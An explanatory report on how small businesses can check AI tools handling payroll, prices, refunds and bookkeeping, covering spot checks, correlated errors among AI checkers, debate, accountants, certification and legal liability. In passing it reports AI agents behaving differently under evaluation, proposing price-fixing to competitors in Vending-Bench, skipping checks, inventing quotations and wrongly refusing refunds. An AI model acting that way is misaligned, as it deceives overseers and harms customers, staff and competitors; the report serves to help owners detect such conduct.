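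These figures probably understate how well reconciliation finds ordinary AI errors, because a dishonest bookkeeper works hard to make the accounts balance, while a tool that enters a refund twice doesn't conceal the mistake. Fraud is a better comparison for misaligned behaviour, in which the accounts may balance even though somebody suffers a loss they don't record. But employees who report fraud have often seen or heard something suspicious at work, and they would have no chance to overhear an AI tool.

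Even with tips, the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. ACFE also found that only 24% of victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline or similar way to report suspicions, compared with 85% of larger ones. A shop with 12 employees hardly needs a hotline, but it does need payslips that show hours and rates clearly enough for each employee to check, and a customer complaints address that the reply tool doesn't handle. If the tool answers complaints about its own refusals, the owner may never see them.

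Customers rarely complain about mistakes in their favour, but complaints are one of the better ways to detect wrongful refusals, even if most customers give up. Suppose each of the 20 customers wrongly refused in a month has a 10% chance of writing again. The owner then has an 88% chance of getting at least one such complaint that month, but only a 61% chance of getting two or more. A single complaint looks like one unhappy customer, so the owner should read several months of complaints together to look for a pattern.

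### Trials and spot checks

Before relying on a tool, the owner can run it alongside the old method and compare the results. If both prepare the same three payrolls, the owner has 36 pairs of payslips to compare. If the tool gets 2% of payslips wrong, there is a 52% chance that at least one of its 36 is wrong. A spreadsheet can find every pair that differs, so the owner doesn't have to rely on noticing an odd figure. If the old method takes three hours per payroll, the trial takes nine hours and costs $270.

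A trial tests the tool only on cases that come up during the trial period. Three paydays in spring may include no holiday bonus and no employee who leaves halfway through a pay period. The owner can fill some of these gaps by running the tool on old payrolls that included something unusual and whose correct results are known. Rerunning the same payrolls every few months also shows whether the tool has changed, for instance because the vendor has switched to a new model.

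Trials are less reliable for catching misaligned behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and a tool may write more carefully when the owner is reading every draft. It is therefore better to wait until the tool has sent its messages and then choose some to check.

Surprise spot checks seem to work against human fraud. According to ACFE, the median fraud lasted 8 months and cost $74,000 at organisations that carried out surprise audits, compared with 16 months and $149,000 at those that didn't. Well-run organisations are more likely to do surprise audits, so the audits may not explain the whole difference. Only 16% of the victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees used surprise audits.

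ACFE reports a similar pattern for job rotation and compulsory holidays, with a median loss of $65,000 where organisations used them and $128,000 where they did not. When a bookkeeper is away, the colleague who covers may notice something strange. The shop could check its payroll tool in a similar way, by preparing one payroll by hand every quarter. This would expose differences between the two methods and make sure somebody still knew how to pay the staff.

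### A year of checks in the example shop

These are rough estimates of the time the main checks would take once the owner had set them up:

| Check | Time | Hours a year | Could it reveal misaligned behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 12 payslips | 36 minutes a payday | 15.6 | Sometimes |
| Compare hours with the time clock | 5 minutes a payday | 2.2 | Yes, if the tool trims hours |
| Reconcile with the bank and supplier invoices | 30 minutes a month | 6 | Rarely |
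| Update price floors and ceilings | 20 minutes a month | 4 | Only large price changes |
| Read ten refusals and count refunds | 15 minutes a month | 3 | Yes |
| Read complaints | 15 minutes a month | 3 | Yes |
| Rerun old payrolls | 1 hour a quarter | 4 | Rarely |

The checks take a total of about 38 hours a year, or 44 minutes a week, which costs $1,134 at $30 an hour. Reading every customer message would take 120 hours. If the tools save the owner less than 38 hours a year, the shop would be better off without them.

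None of the checks on this list would reliably reveal that the tool had lied to a supplier or agreed on prices with a competitor. To catch either, the owner would have to read some of the tool's messages to other businesses.

### How official advice compares

Australian agencies have published some of the most relevant official advice. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) sets out six practices for organisations that are beginning to use AI. Many of the 30 recommendations under these practices match the checks above. It advises firms to test a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, give people a way to challenge its decisions, and ensure a person can pause, override or roll it back. It also advises basing the amount of human oversight on how much the system does by itself and how much harm it could cause.

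This is sensible but gives no figures. An owner who accepts that high-stakes decisions need human review still doesn't know whether to read 30 messages or 300. The order is also questionable for a small firm. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre marks 13 recommendations as places to start, including a written AI policy and a register of every AI system in use. Its advice to make sure critical work can continue if the AI fails comes later. A shop that can't pay its staff without the tool needs a backup more urgently than a register.

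Few firms seem to have a written AI policy. Vido (2026), in *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses*, reports that 85% of small and medium-sized Australian firms have no formal policy on AI, based on a survey by MYOB, the business-software company where Vido works. The figure is weak evidence of how carefully those firms check their tools, since an owner with five employees can check every payslip without writing a policy.

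The Australian Signals Directorate is much stricter about agents. It says that organisations should use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Payroll fails that test because it involves wages and bank details, and a mistake can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Taken literally, the advice rules out some of the main jobs for which vendors sell agents to small firms. But it is mainly meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and an owner could reasonably let an agent prepare a payroll that only a person can submit. This limits the damage from a wrong payment but not from a leak of the staff's details.

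The Australian Signals Directorate also has a guide for small businesses, which advises them to verify what AI tools produce and to review AI-based work regularly, in real time for critical tasks. But most of the nine items on its checklist concern data and security, and only one is about checking output: "I know where and how to fact-check the AI system's outputs." To tick that item honestly for payroll, an owner needs a record that the tool didn't produce, such as time-clock entries.

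Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* concludes from this advice that a person should approve anything hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers. This is a good rule for payments and deletions, but applying it to messages would mean approving 7,200 a year in the example shop, which would cost about four times the expected saving. It would be cheaper to require approval only for messages that refuse a claim, promise money or quote an unusual price, and to check a sample of the rest. However, the tool or another program would have to sort the messages, and it may sort some of them wrongly.

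### Do short lists of basic controls work?

Cybersecurity has the best evidence that a few standard precautions can protect firms without much expertise. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies organisations that adopt five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. In the basic version, firms assess themselves and a certification body verifies their answers. In April 2023, about 69% of certified organisations had fewer than 50 staff, according to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT.

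A 2015 study tested the controls against 200 known software weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. DSIT reports that the controls mitigated 99% of them. That figure evidently includes partial mitigation, because *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that the controls completely mitigated 131, or about 66%. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully mitigated 69% of the 137 weaknesses that affected at least one firm, partly mitigated 29% and failed to mitigate 1.5%.

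Insurance claims provide evidence from actual use. DSIT cites 2022 data showing 80% fewer claims from certified organisations than from others with the same insurance policy. The government's current page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, puts the reduction at 92%. Both figures probably exaggerate the effect of the controls, because careful firms are more likely to get certified and would make fewer claims anyway. Many certified organisations told DSIT that they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme.

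The scheme may also correct false confidence. DSIT found that organisations without certification felt about as well informed and confident as those with it, but some certified firms said the process had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. An owner who has never compared the payroll with the time clock may likewise feel confident without knowing what the comparison would show.

Badva and colleagues reconstructed 45 real breaches from a security company's reports and marked each point at which a control could have stopped the attacker. The five controls could have stopped most attacks at the start. Once an attacker was inside, organisations often also needed backups, logs and monitoring to notice the attack and recover from it. Price floors and spending caps likewise prevent some harm but don't help the owner repair the rest, so the shop should also keep dated copies of its ledger,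 price list and customer records where the tool can't change them.

The comparison with AI tools has limits. Thousands of firms run the same software with the same known flaws, so one list of controls can protect them all. Whether a wage is wrong or a refusal is unfair depends on the firm's own rules, so a standard list could include comparing hours with the time clock but could not define which refunds are fair. The Australian AI guidance is also too new to be backed by years of insurance claims.

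Even a list that works may reach few firms. Ten years after Cyber Essentials began, just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations (under 1%) held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Others follow the controls without a certificate. Among organisations that signed up, 35% told DSIT their main reason was that government contracts required it, the most common answer.

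## Can a second AI or an outside professional do the checking?

A second AI can catch many of the first one's mistakes for very little money, but fewer than its own accuracy suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. An outside accountant can catch mistakes that take professional judgement to spot, but an owner who can't tell whether the books are right will also find it hard to tell whether the accountant checked them properly.

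### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose the shop has a second AI prepare the payroll separately and compares the two sets of figures. The first AI gets 10% of the pay amounts wrong and the second gets 5% wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses these same rates to show how much it matters whether the mistakes overlap. If the mistakes are independent, both AIs are wrong on 0.5% of the amounts. If the second AI errs only where the first does, both are wrong on 5%, ten times as many.

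In general, if the error rates are *p* and *q*, the share of cases that both get wrong is

*p* × *q* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)),

where *r* is the correlation between their mistakes. For the shop's 312 pay amounts a year, this gives:

| Correlation between mistakes | Both wrong | Amounts a year | Share of the first AI's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 1.6 | 95% |
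| 0.26 | 2.2% | 6.9 | 78% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 8.9 | 71% |
| 0.69 (the most possible here) | 5% | 15.6 | 50% |

The two middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured in 15 freely downloadable models judging true and false statements. At a correlation of 0.36, the owner would have to settle about 29 disagreements a year, roughly one per payday, and 22 of them would be real errors by the first AI. That is a worthwhile result for little work, and a higher hit rate than most people achieved in the experiments on automation bias. Two AIs can also get the same payslip wrong by different amounts, and comparing their answers would expose that too.

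However, these correlations come from models that judged the same statements separately. Gorbett and colleagues warn that mistakes may overlap more when one model reviews another's work, which is cheaper and more common.

Buying the second AI from a different company helps less than one would hope. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The checker's accuracy mattered at least as much. In the payroll example, a checker with a 2% error rate and a correlation of 0.36 would leave about five shared errors a year, fewer than a checker from a different family with a 5% error rate.

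### How alike language models are

AI models share many of their mistakes, and the overlap seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

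Shared mistakes also distort the grades one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model grade the answers of a small Qwen model and a large Llama model. It judged the small Qwen model right 71% of the time and the Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

Adding more AIs may help the owner less than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they count as about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could get past 2.6. The best single model clearly beat the majority vote of all nine on two of the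 three main tests and tied with it on the third. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure of independence, which is a reason to keep a person among the checkers even if that person is less accurate than the models.

There are some questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 hard mathematics problems to 67 models, including leading ones from mid-2026. Every model failed the same 17 problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Similarly, if a shop owner agreed a higher Saturday rate with one employee and never wrote it down, every AI will calculate the same wrong wage.

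The shop should also give its second AI the original timesheets and leave out the first AI's summary, especially a line such as "all hours reconciled", because a false assurance could lead it to miss errors. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had AI models look for security flaws in software, using notes from an automated analysis, some of them false. False notes that a safety check was present cut the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models checked the code. People also tend to miss problems when an automated aid raises no warning. Having a model verify each note in a separate step raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and uncertain.

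### Fixed rules against AI auditors

Perhaps the second checker should be ordinary software rather than a language model. It can apply fixed rules, such as "no invoice number may appear twice", and it works differently from a model, so it makes different mistakes.

*Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, November 2026) tested both kinds of checker on the tax records of invented Brazilian companies. Each company had a full year of invoices, ledger entries, tax filings and scanned documents. A program planted errors in them, such as a duplicate entry, a private expense recorded as a business one, or a December sale whose delivery stamp was from January. The score was the money a company could expect to lose. A missed error cost the legal penalty, in some cases multiplied by an assumed 15% chance of a tax audit, and each false alarm cost 250 reais (R$) of professional time.

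These are the average losses for 60 companies whose scans were crooked and blurred:

| Method | Expected loss per company |
|---|---|
| File without checking | R$26,430 |
| Basic rules | R$12,768 |
| Basic rules, then an AI agent that can view the scans | R$7,458 |
| Strong rules, with ordinary text-recognition software | R$4,514 |
| Strong rules, then an AI agent | R$3,835 |
| Strong rules, with an AI model transcribing the scans | R$682 |

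The strong rules included four extra checks of the kind an auditor would make, and they beat the agents without those checks. Adding an agent to the strong rules slightly lowered the average loss, but the reduction could be due to chance. The agent found 9 more real errors but raised 123 more false alarms, which left 45 of the 60 companies worse off and 9 better off. On average, the agent was worth adding only if a false alarm cost less than about R$581.

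The model was most useful for transcribing the scanned pages. It read each page once, the rules checked for errors, and together they found 121 of the 123 planted errors.

A check that always runs is more useful than one an agent can choose to skip. In an earlier round, agents decided for themselves whether to run the basic rules. Two of them lost an average of R$12,331 and R$13,955 per company, compared with R$9,140 for the rules alone, even though a set-up mistake had let the agents see hints about the planted errors. In about four in ten attempts, they used up their allowed steps without reporting anything.

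Theodoro and Theodoro call all these results exploratory because they had committed in advance to downgrade the findings if their quality control failed, and it could confirm only 121 of the 123 planted errors. The agents on these 60 companies all ran one inexpensive model, with a prompt saying that rejected findings carried no penalty, which may have encouraged false alarms. The study also had no human accountant for comparison.

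The rules also had an unfair advantage, because they looked for some of the same keywords used by the program that planted the errors. When the researchers reworded 60 errors, the rules missed all of them and an agent found 35. The agent found all 15 of the delivery dates written in a format the rules couldn't read, a gap that one more rule would fix. It found 20 of the other 45, which expressed the same meaning in different words. Fixed rules catch errors that someone anticipated, and a model can catch some of the others, but not reliably.

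A shop can use an AI model to turn supplier invoices and handwritten timesheets into spreadsheet rows, and a few formulas can flag duplicate invoice numbers, hours that don't match the payroll and payments with no invoice. The owner or a bookkeeper has to write the formulas only once. They will give the same result for the same data every month, whichever model the vendor is using.

### Two AIs argue and the owner decides

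A more ambitious idea is to have two AIs argue opposite sides of a question while a person who couldn't answer it alone picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent.

Early results were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about a short story they weren't allowed to read. They got 60% right with no help, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate between two AIs. The debating AIs could read the story, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine, so the people judging the debate had some solid evidence.

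Later work has been more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known scientific developments, with no hidden text to quote from. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers, while a single adviser made no clear difference. People who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time. Less capable AI models mostly gained nothing as judges, and one small model's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, so the owner can't safely hand the judging to a cheap AI.

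An unsure judge is also easy to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own answers. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive to people already confident of the truth. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study that used debates to train models, one critic routinely invented quotations and easily swayed the AI judge.

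Most of the benefit may come from a single objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI judges on programming and logic problems. A critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

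For the shop, this suggests a ten-minute routine for questions where a mistake would be expensive, such as whether the $2,400 paid to a builder counts as a repair. The owner asks a capable model for the strongest case against the bookkeeping tool's answer, with quotations from the tax authority's guidance, then checks that the quotations appear in the guidance itself. The routine can't catch silent errors, because the owner has to know there is a question to ask.

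### Buying a check that the buyer cannot judge

Hiring a person raises a different problem, because the seller of a service may know better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer may be unable to judge the quality even afterwards. Economists call such a service a credence good, and car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. The seller can do too little, do too much, or charge for work that never happened.

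In a 2006 survey of this research, the economists Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer identified two conditions, which *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) summarises. Under liability, the seller has to solve the customer's problem. Under verifiability, the customer can see which service the seller provided.

A simple model in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) shows why either condition can be enough. Selfish sellers compete for customers who need either a cheap treatment or an expensive one. With no safeguards, buyers and sellers together earn 12. If customers can verify the treatment, sellers charge 3 for the cheap one and 7 for the expensive one. Sellers make the same profit on both at those prices, so they gain nothing by recommending the wrong one, and total earnings double to 24. Total earnings also reach 24 under liability. Sellers then bill everybody for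 the expensive treatment, but customers expect this and competition holds the price at 5, much like a flat fee.

Liability works less well for bookkeeping than for car repairs, because a bookkeeping error is harder to notice than a car that still won't start. Suppose an accountant charges $350 for a quarterly check. A thorough job takes $300 of the accountant's time and a quick skim takes $100, so skimming saves $200. If skimming has a 10% chance of leading to a mistake the owner later discovers, being thorough makes financial sense only if the accountant expects to lose more than $2,000 each time that happens. For a silent error, the chance of discovery may be 1%, which raises the threshold to $20,000.

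Reputation has the same weakness. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) models it as customers' ability to recognise a seller who has mistreated them before. A shop that uses the same accountant every year can do that only if it finds out about the mistreatment.

Verifiable results are therefore the better safeguard. The owner can ask for a list of every difference the accountant found and the record used to resolve it, which is hard to produce without doing the work. The owner can also change five entries in a copy of last quarter's books and ask for a check. A checker that catches 60% of errors has only a 1% chance of missing all five, while one that catches 20% has a 33% chance. The same test works on a second AI, and the owner needs only domain knowledge to set it. However, it measures the checker only on errors the owner could think of.

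A second opinion makes dishonest advice riskier for the adviser, but the shop pays twice for the diagnosis. Separating diagnosis from repair is often cheaper. A consultant who recommends a $3,000 clean-up of the books, and would do the work, gains by finding more wrong. The owner can instead pay a fixed fee for the diagnosis and ask somebody else to quote for the work. But the second person also has to learn how the shop runs, which in a business this small may take longer than the repair.

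### Accountants and bookkeepers

The accountant at least works for the owner, who pays the fee, but the owner should find out what that fee covers. American accountants distinguish three services. In a compilation, they arrange the firm's own figures into financial statements and give no assurance that the figures are right. In a review, they ask questions and look for figures that seem odd. They test the figures against outside evidence only in an audit. An owner who hands over a spreadsheet each January and gets back a set of accounts may have bought a compilation and mistaken it for a check.

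Fees vary widely, so these figures assume $100 an hour. Paying an accountant to spend three minutes checking each of the 312 payslips would cost $1,560 a year, but would save only about $300 if the owner had already checked them.

The money is better spent on having an accountant review judgement calls. Two hours a quarter on the largest and most unusual entries would cost $800 a year, and would pay for itself by preventing one $4,000 tax mistake every five years. The accountant is also much better able than the owner to notice when a new storeroom has been wrongly recorded as a repair.

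Unlike an owner, an accountant can also compare one client's results with those of others. Subpostmasters struggled to show that Horizon was at fault partly because each could see only one branch. Suppose a payroll tool's fault affects 5% of the firms that use it. An accountant with 40 clients on that tool has an 87% chance of having at least one affected client and a 60% chance of having two or more, which would start to suggest that the software is at fault.

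Accountants are much less useful for detecting misaligned behaviour, because a wrongly refused refund doesn't appear in the records they see. An accountant might notice that the shop refunds half as much as similar shops, but few owners ask their accountant to make that comparison.

### When the accountant uses the same model

AI has made accountants faster, but some of the time saved may have come from checking less. In Choi and Xie's survey, accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week. If they worked the same hours, each client got about 35% less of their time.

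The greater danger is that the accountant checks the shop's books with the model that wrote them. Suppose Claude files the storeroom under repairs, and the accountant pastes the ledger into Claude and asks whether anything looks wrong. Claude will often repeat its own mistake, as models did on the hard tasks in APEX-Accounting. The owner has then paid for a professional opinion but received Claude's opinion again, under the accountant's name. This arrangement is close to the bottom row of the payroll table above.

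Accountants can benefit from AI and keep their independent judgment, for example by working out how to treat the largest entries themselves before using a model to search thousands of small ones for duplicates. Reading the model's answer first puts that independence at risk, particularly for junior staff.

A fallible tool may also change how honest the advice is. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models experts who sometimes misdiagnose a problem by accident. When most experts are dishonest, more of these errors lead experts to deliberately provide more or less than the customer needs more often. When nearly all are honest, more errors have the opposite effect, because customers trust the advice less and this pushes the remaining dishonest experts to tell the truth. Accountancy is probably closer to the second case, which is somewhat reassuring. But the model assumes that customers know how often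 experts err, and few owners know which AI their accountant uses.

An owner can ask the accountant which AI tools they use, for which parts of the work, and which original records a person looks at. "We check it against the bank feed and the signed timesheets" is a good answer even if the accountant and the shop both use Claude, because those records don't depend on any model.

### The vendor's own reviewers

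Some vendors employ people to review their software's work and recover the cost through subscriptions. They include the review for every customer or sell it as a more expensive plan with a named bookkeeper. These reviewers know how the tool tends to fail and can see many customers at once, but they usually don't know the details of an individual firm, such as who earns more on Saturdays.

How much this protects one shop depends on how many items the reviewers read. A vendor might have 10,000 customers who each send 600 messages a month, and staff who read one message in a thousand. If a fault spoiled 1% of all messages, the 6,000 they read would include about 60 bad ones. Reviewers who spot 40% of bad messages would catch about 24, more than enough to reveal the fault. But they would read, on average, fewer than one message a month from each shop, so they would almost certainly miss a fault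 caused by one shop's own refund policy.

The vendor also controls how faults are diagnosed and repaired, and it loses sales when bad news about the product gets out. For years, Fujitsu knew about some defects in Horizon that subpostmasters knew nothing about. Before paying extra for "human review", an owner should ask whether a person reads every item or only those the software flags, and whether the vendor tells customers when it finds a fault that may have affected them.

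### Certificates for AI products

Certification spreads the cost of a serious test over everyone who uses the product. If an assessment costs $60,000 and the vendor has 10,000 customers, it costs $6 per customer. No shop could afford to commission one alone. Certification also makes testing faster. A tester needs about 300 correct payslips in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. The shop takes almost a year to produce that many, but a testing company can run them in an afternoon.

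The certificates that vendors most often advertise don't show an owner how many mistakes a tool makes, for example in payslips. For a SOC 2 report, an American vendor hires an accounting firm to examine its controls. The examination always covers security, but it covers the accuracy of processing only if the vendor asks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, concerns how an organisation manages its AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. Both are still useful, particularly to a firm about to upload its employees' bank details.

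In both cases the vendor chooses and pays the assessor, who has a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again. Publishing the test and its results would help, because rivals and researchers could then check them. A certifier that uses an AI to mark the answers should also compare a sample of its marks with known correct answers, because Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models less accurate than itself. It marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

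A certificate can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because the vendor may switch the model behind the tool. The owner should check which model version the assessor tested and whether the tool still uses it.

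## Who is answerable when nobody notices?

A small firm is usually answerable to its employees, its customers and the tax authorities, even when the vendor's tool made the mistake. It can try to recover its losses from the vendor, but the contract often makes that difficult. Newer laws also require firms to oversee some AI tools. These laws apply much more clearly to hiring and managing staff than to payroll, prices or refunds, and the main European duties don't start until December 2027.

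### Wages and payroll taxes

An employer owes its staff the right wages, whoever or whatever calculates them. Similarly, if an American employer sends its payroll taxes to a payroll company that fails to pass them on, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, generally still holds the employer responsible. If that happened to $5,000 of the shop's taxes, the shop could have to pay it again and then try to get the money back from the payroll company.

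A firm can transfer some of this risk by using a professional employer organisation (PEO), a company that takes on part of the employer's legal role. Paychex's *AI Gave You Enterprise HR Tools. But Did You Read the Fine Print?* (2026) argues that nearly every contract for purely AI-based personnel software leaves the customer to deal with any illegal decision, and recommends a PEO instead. This is a sales article that doesn't quote any contracts, but a firm could still usefully ask any provider who pays the fine. Liability also varies among PEOs. One certified by the IRS generally becomes solely liable for the federal payroll taxes on the wages it pays, whereas a firm using an uncertified PEO may remain liable for them.

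A British employer that pays less than the minimum wage must pay the arrears plus a penalty of up to twice that amount, capped at £20,000 per worker. Suppose a payroll tool deducts ten minutes from every shift, so that 12 employees on the minimum wage of £12.71 an hour lose a total of 18 hours' pay each payday. After a year, the arrears would be about £5,950, and the full penalty would bring the total to about £17,800. Paying promptly halves the penalty, but the employer is liable even if it didn't notice the error.

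In the United States, an employer that breaks the federal wage law normally owes the missing pay plus the same amount in damages. A court can reduce the damages if the employer acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think its pay was legal. Simply trusting the software probably wouldn't help to show this, but dated records of the owner comparing payroll with the time clock probably would.

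The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more of its cost can fall on the employee. Federal wage claims normally reach back only two years, or three if the employer broke the law wilfully. If the shop's tool leaves out someone's overtime pay for five years, that person may never recover the first two or three years' worth under federal law.

### Prices

A shop is more likely to be held to a mistaken price if the price is plausible. In English and American law, an advertised price is usually an invitation to customers to make an offer, so the shop can refuse the order. Once it accepts, it generally has to sell at that price unless the buyer knew, or should have known, that the price was a mistake.

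Thrift's *Who's Liable When Your AI Agent Makes a Bad Call?* describes a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. A buyer would struggle to persuade a court that this was a genuine offer. But if a shop's AI tool sells a $12 product for $8, the customer has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the shop bears the loss. Owners are also least likely to notice errors of this size.

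Some American states have added rules about how firms set prices. Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses to display a notice when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. The notice is required for a tool that charges returning customers more, but not for one that changes everyone's price when stock runs low. The owner therefore has to know what data the tool uses, and the vendor may not make that obvious.

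From January 2026, California's competition law covers pricing algorithms that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring another business to adopt the prices it recommends. Subscribing to a popular pricing tool is not an offence in itself. The law would probably do little about tools that learn to keep prices high without any agreement, as the German petrol stations' software may have done.

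An agent creates a more serious legal risk when it emails a competitor to propose a minimum price, as several did in Vending-Bench. Because the firm let the agent negotiate for it, a court would probably hold the firm responsible for any agreement, even if the owner never saw the emails.

### Promises to customers

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused.

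Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

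The Air Canada ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it depended on Moffatt's reliance being reasonable, so Thrift overstates it in concluding that courts now hold companies to whatever their AI says. It would not help someone who had tricked a chatbot into offering an 80% discount. Still, a shop would be unwise to expect a better result than Air Canada got. A small warning that "AI can make mistakes" might not help much, because the airline's link to the correct policy didn't protect it from liability.

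Moffatt had a written promise and knew that the airline had broken it. A customer who is wrongly told that the refund period is over may have an equally good claim without knowing it, and even one who finds out is unlikely to sue over $30. The shop is legally answerable for all twenty wrongful refusals its tool sends each month, but it may never be held to account for any of them.

### Which tools count as high-risk in Europe

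The European Union's AI Act goes further and regulates the oversight itself. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In most cases the vendor is the provider and the shop is the deployer. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their use.

In the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the Commission gives detailed examples of these uses. The guidelines will not be binding, but they are the best indication of how regulators will read the Act. For a small shop, the classification would look roughly like this:

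| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Giving the best shifts to staff with the best ratings | Yes |
| Adjusting pay according to performance | Yes |
| Compiling attendance records into a report | Normally exempt |
| Preparing payroll from recorded hours and agreed rates | Unclear, probably not |
| Pricing products | Normally no |
| Answering customers and deciding refunds | Normally no |
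| Judging a caller's mood from their voice | Yes |
| Assessing whether a person can buy on credit | Yes |

Payroll is the difficult case. The Act covers AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of someone's work, and the Commission includes pay among those terms. It also counts decisions that a person formally makes while relying significantly on the AI. But multiplying recorded hours by an agreed rate doesn't change what anyone is entitled to.

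The Commission's closest example is a tool that compiles attendance records for managers, which is exempt because it only prepares information and does not score or flag staff. Claude's payroll workflow goes slightly further because it flags oddities such as a missing clock punch. A flag that helps to pay someone correctly seems harmless, but using the same records to identify unreliable employees would be evaluating their behaviour, which is high-risk.

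McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary for employers, says that human involvement alone doesn't take a tool out of the high-risk category, so adding an approval step isn't enough. It also says that systems that profile people can't use the exemptions, which means many personnel tools don't qualify for them.

An owner can also take on the vendor's duties by accident, for example by asking a general-purpose assistant to rank 40 applicants for a counter job. Because the user chooses the purpose of such a tool, the user may legally become its provider, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A provider has to produce technical documentation, run a quality management system and have the tool assessed before using it. The vendor doesn't have to help if it has clearly said that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A shop with 12 employees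 could not realistically meet these duties, so it makes more sense for the owner to read the applications.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. A shop could therefore use an older hiring tool for years without the protections a new one would have to provide.

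### What the Act expects of the person in charge

One duty already applies to every firm that uses AI at work, whatever the risk. Article 4 used to require firms to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Firms now have to "take measures to support" that knowledge and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. A small firm can meet the new duty, but an owner could do so with a short course and still be unable to spot a wrong payslip.

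For high-risk systems, Articles 14 and 26 split oversight between the vendor and the firm. The amended text is set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The vendor must design the system so that people can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
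- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

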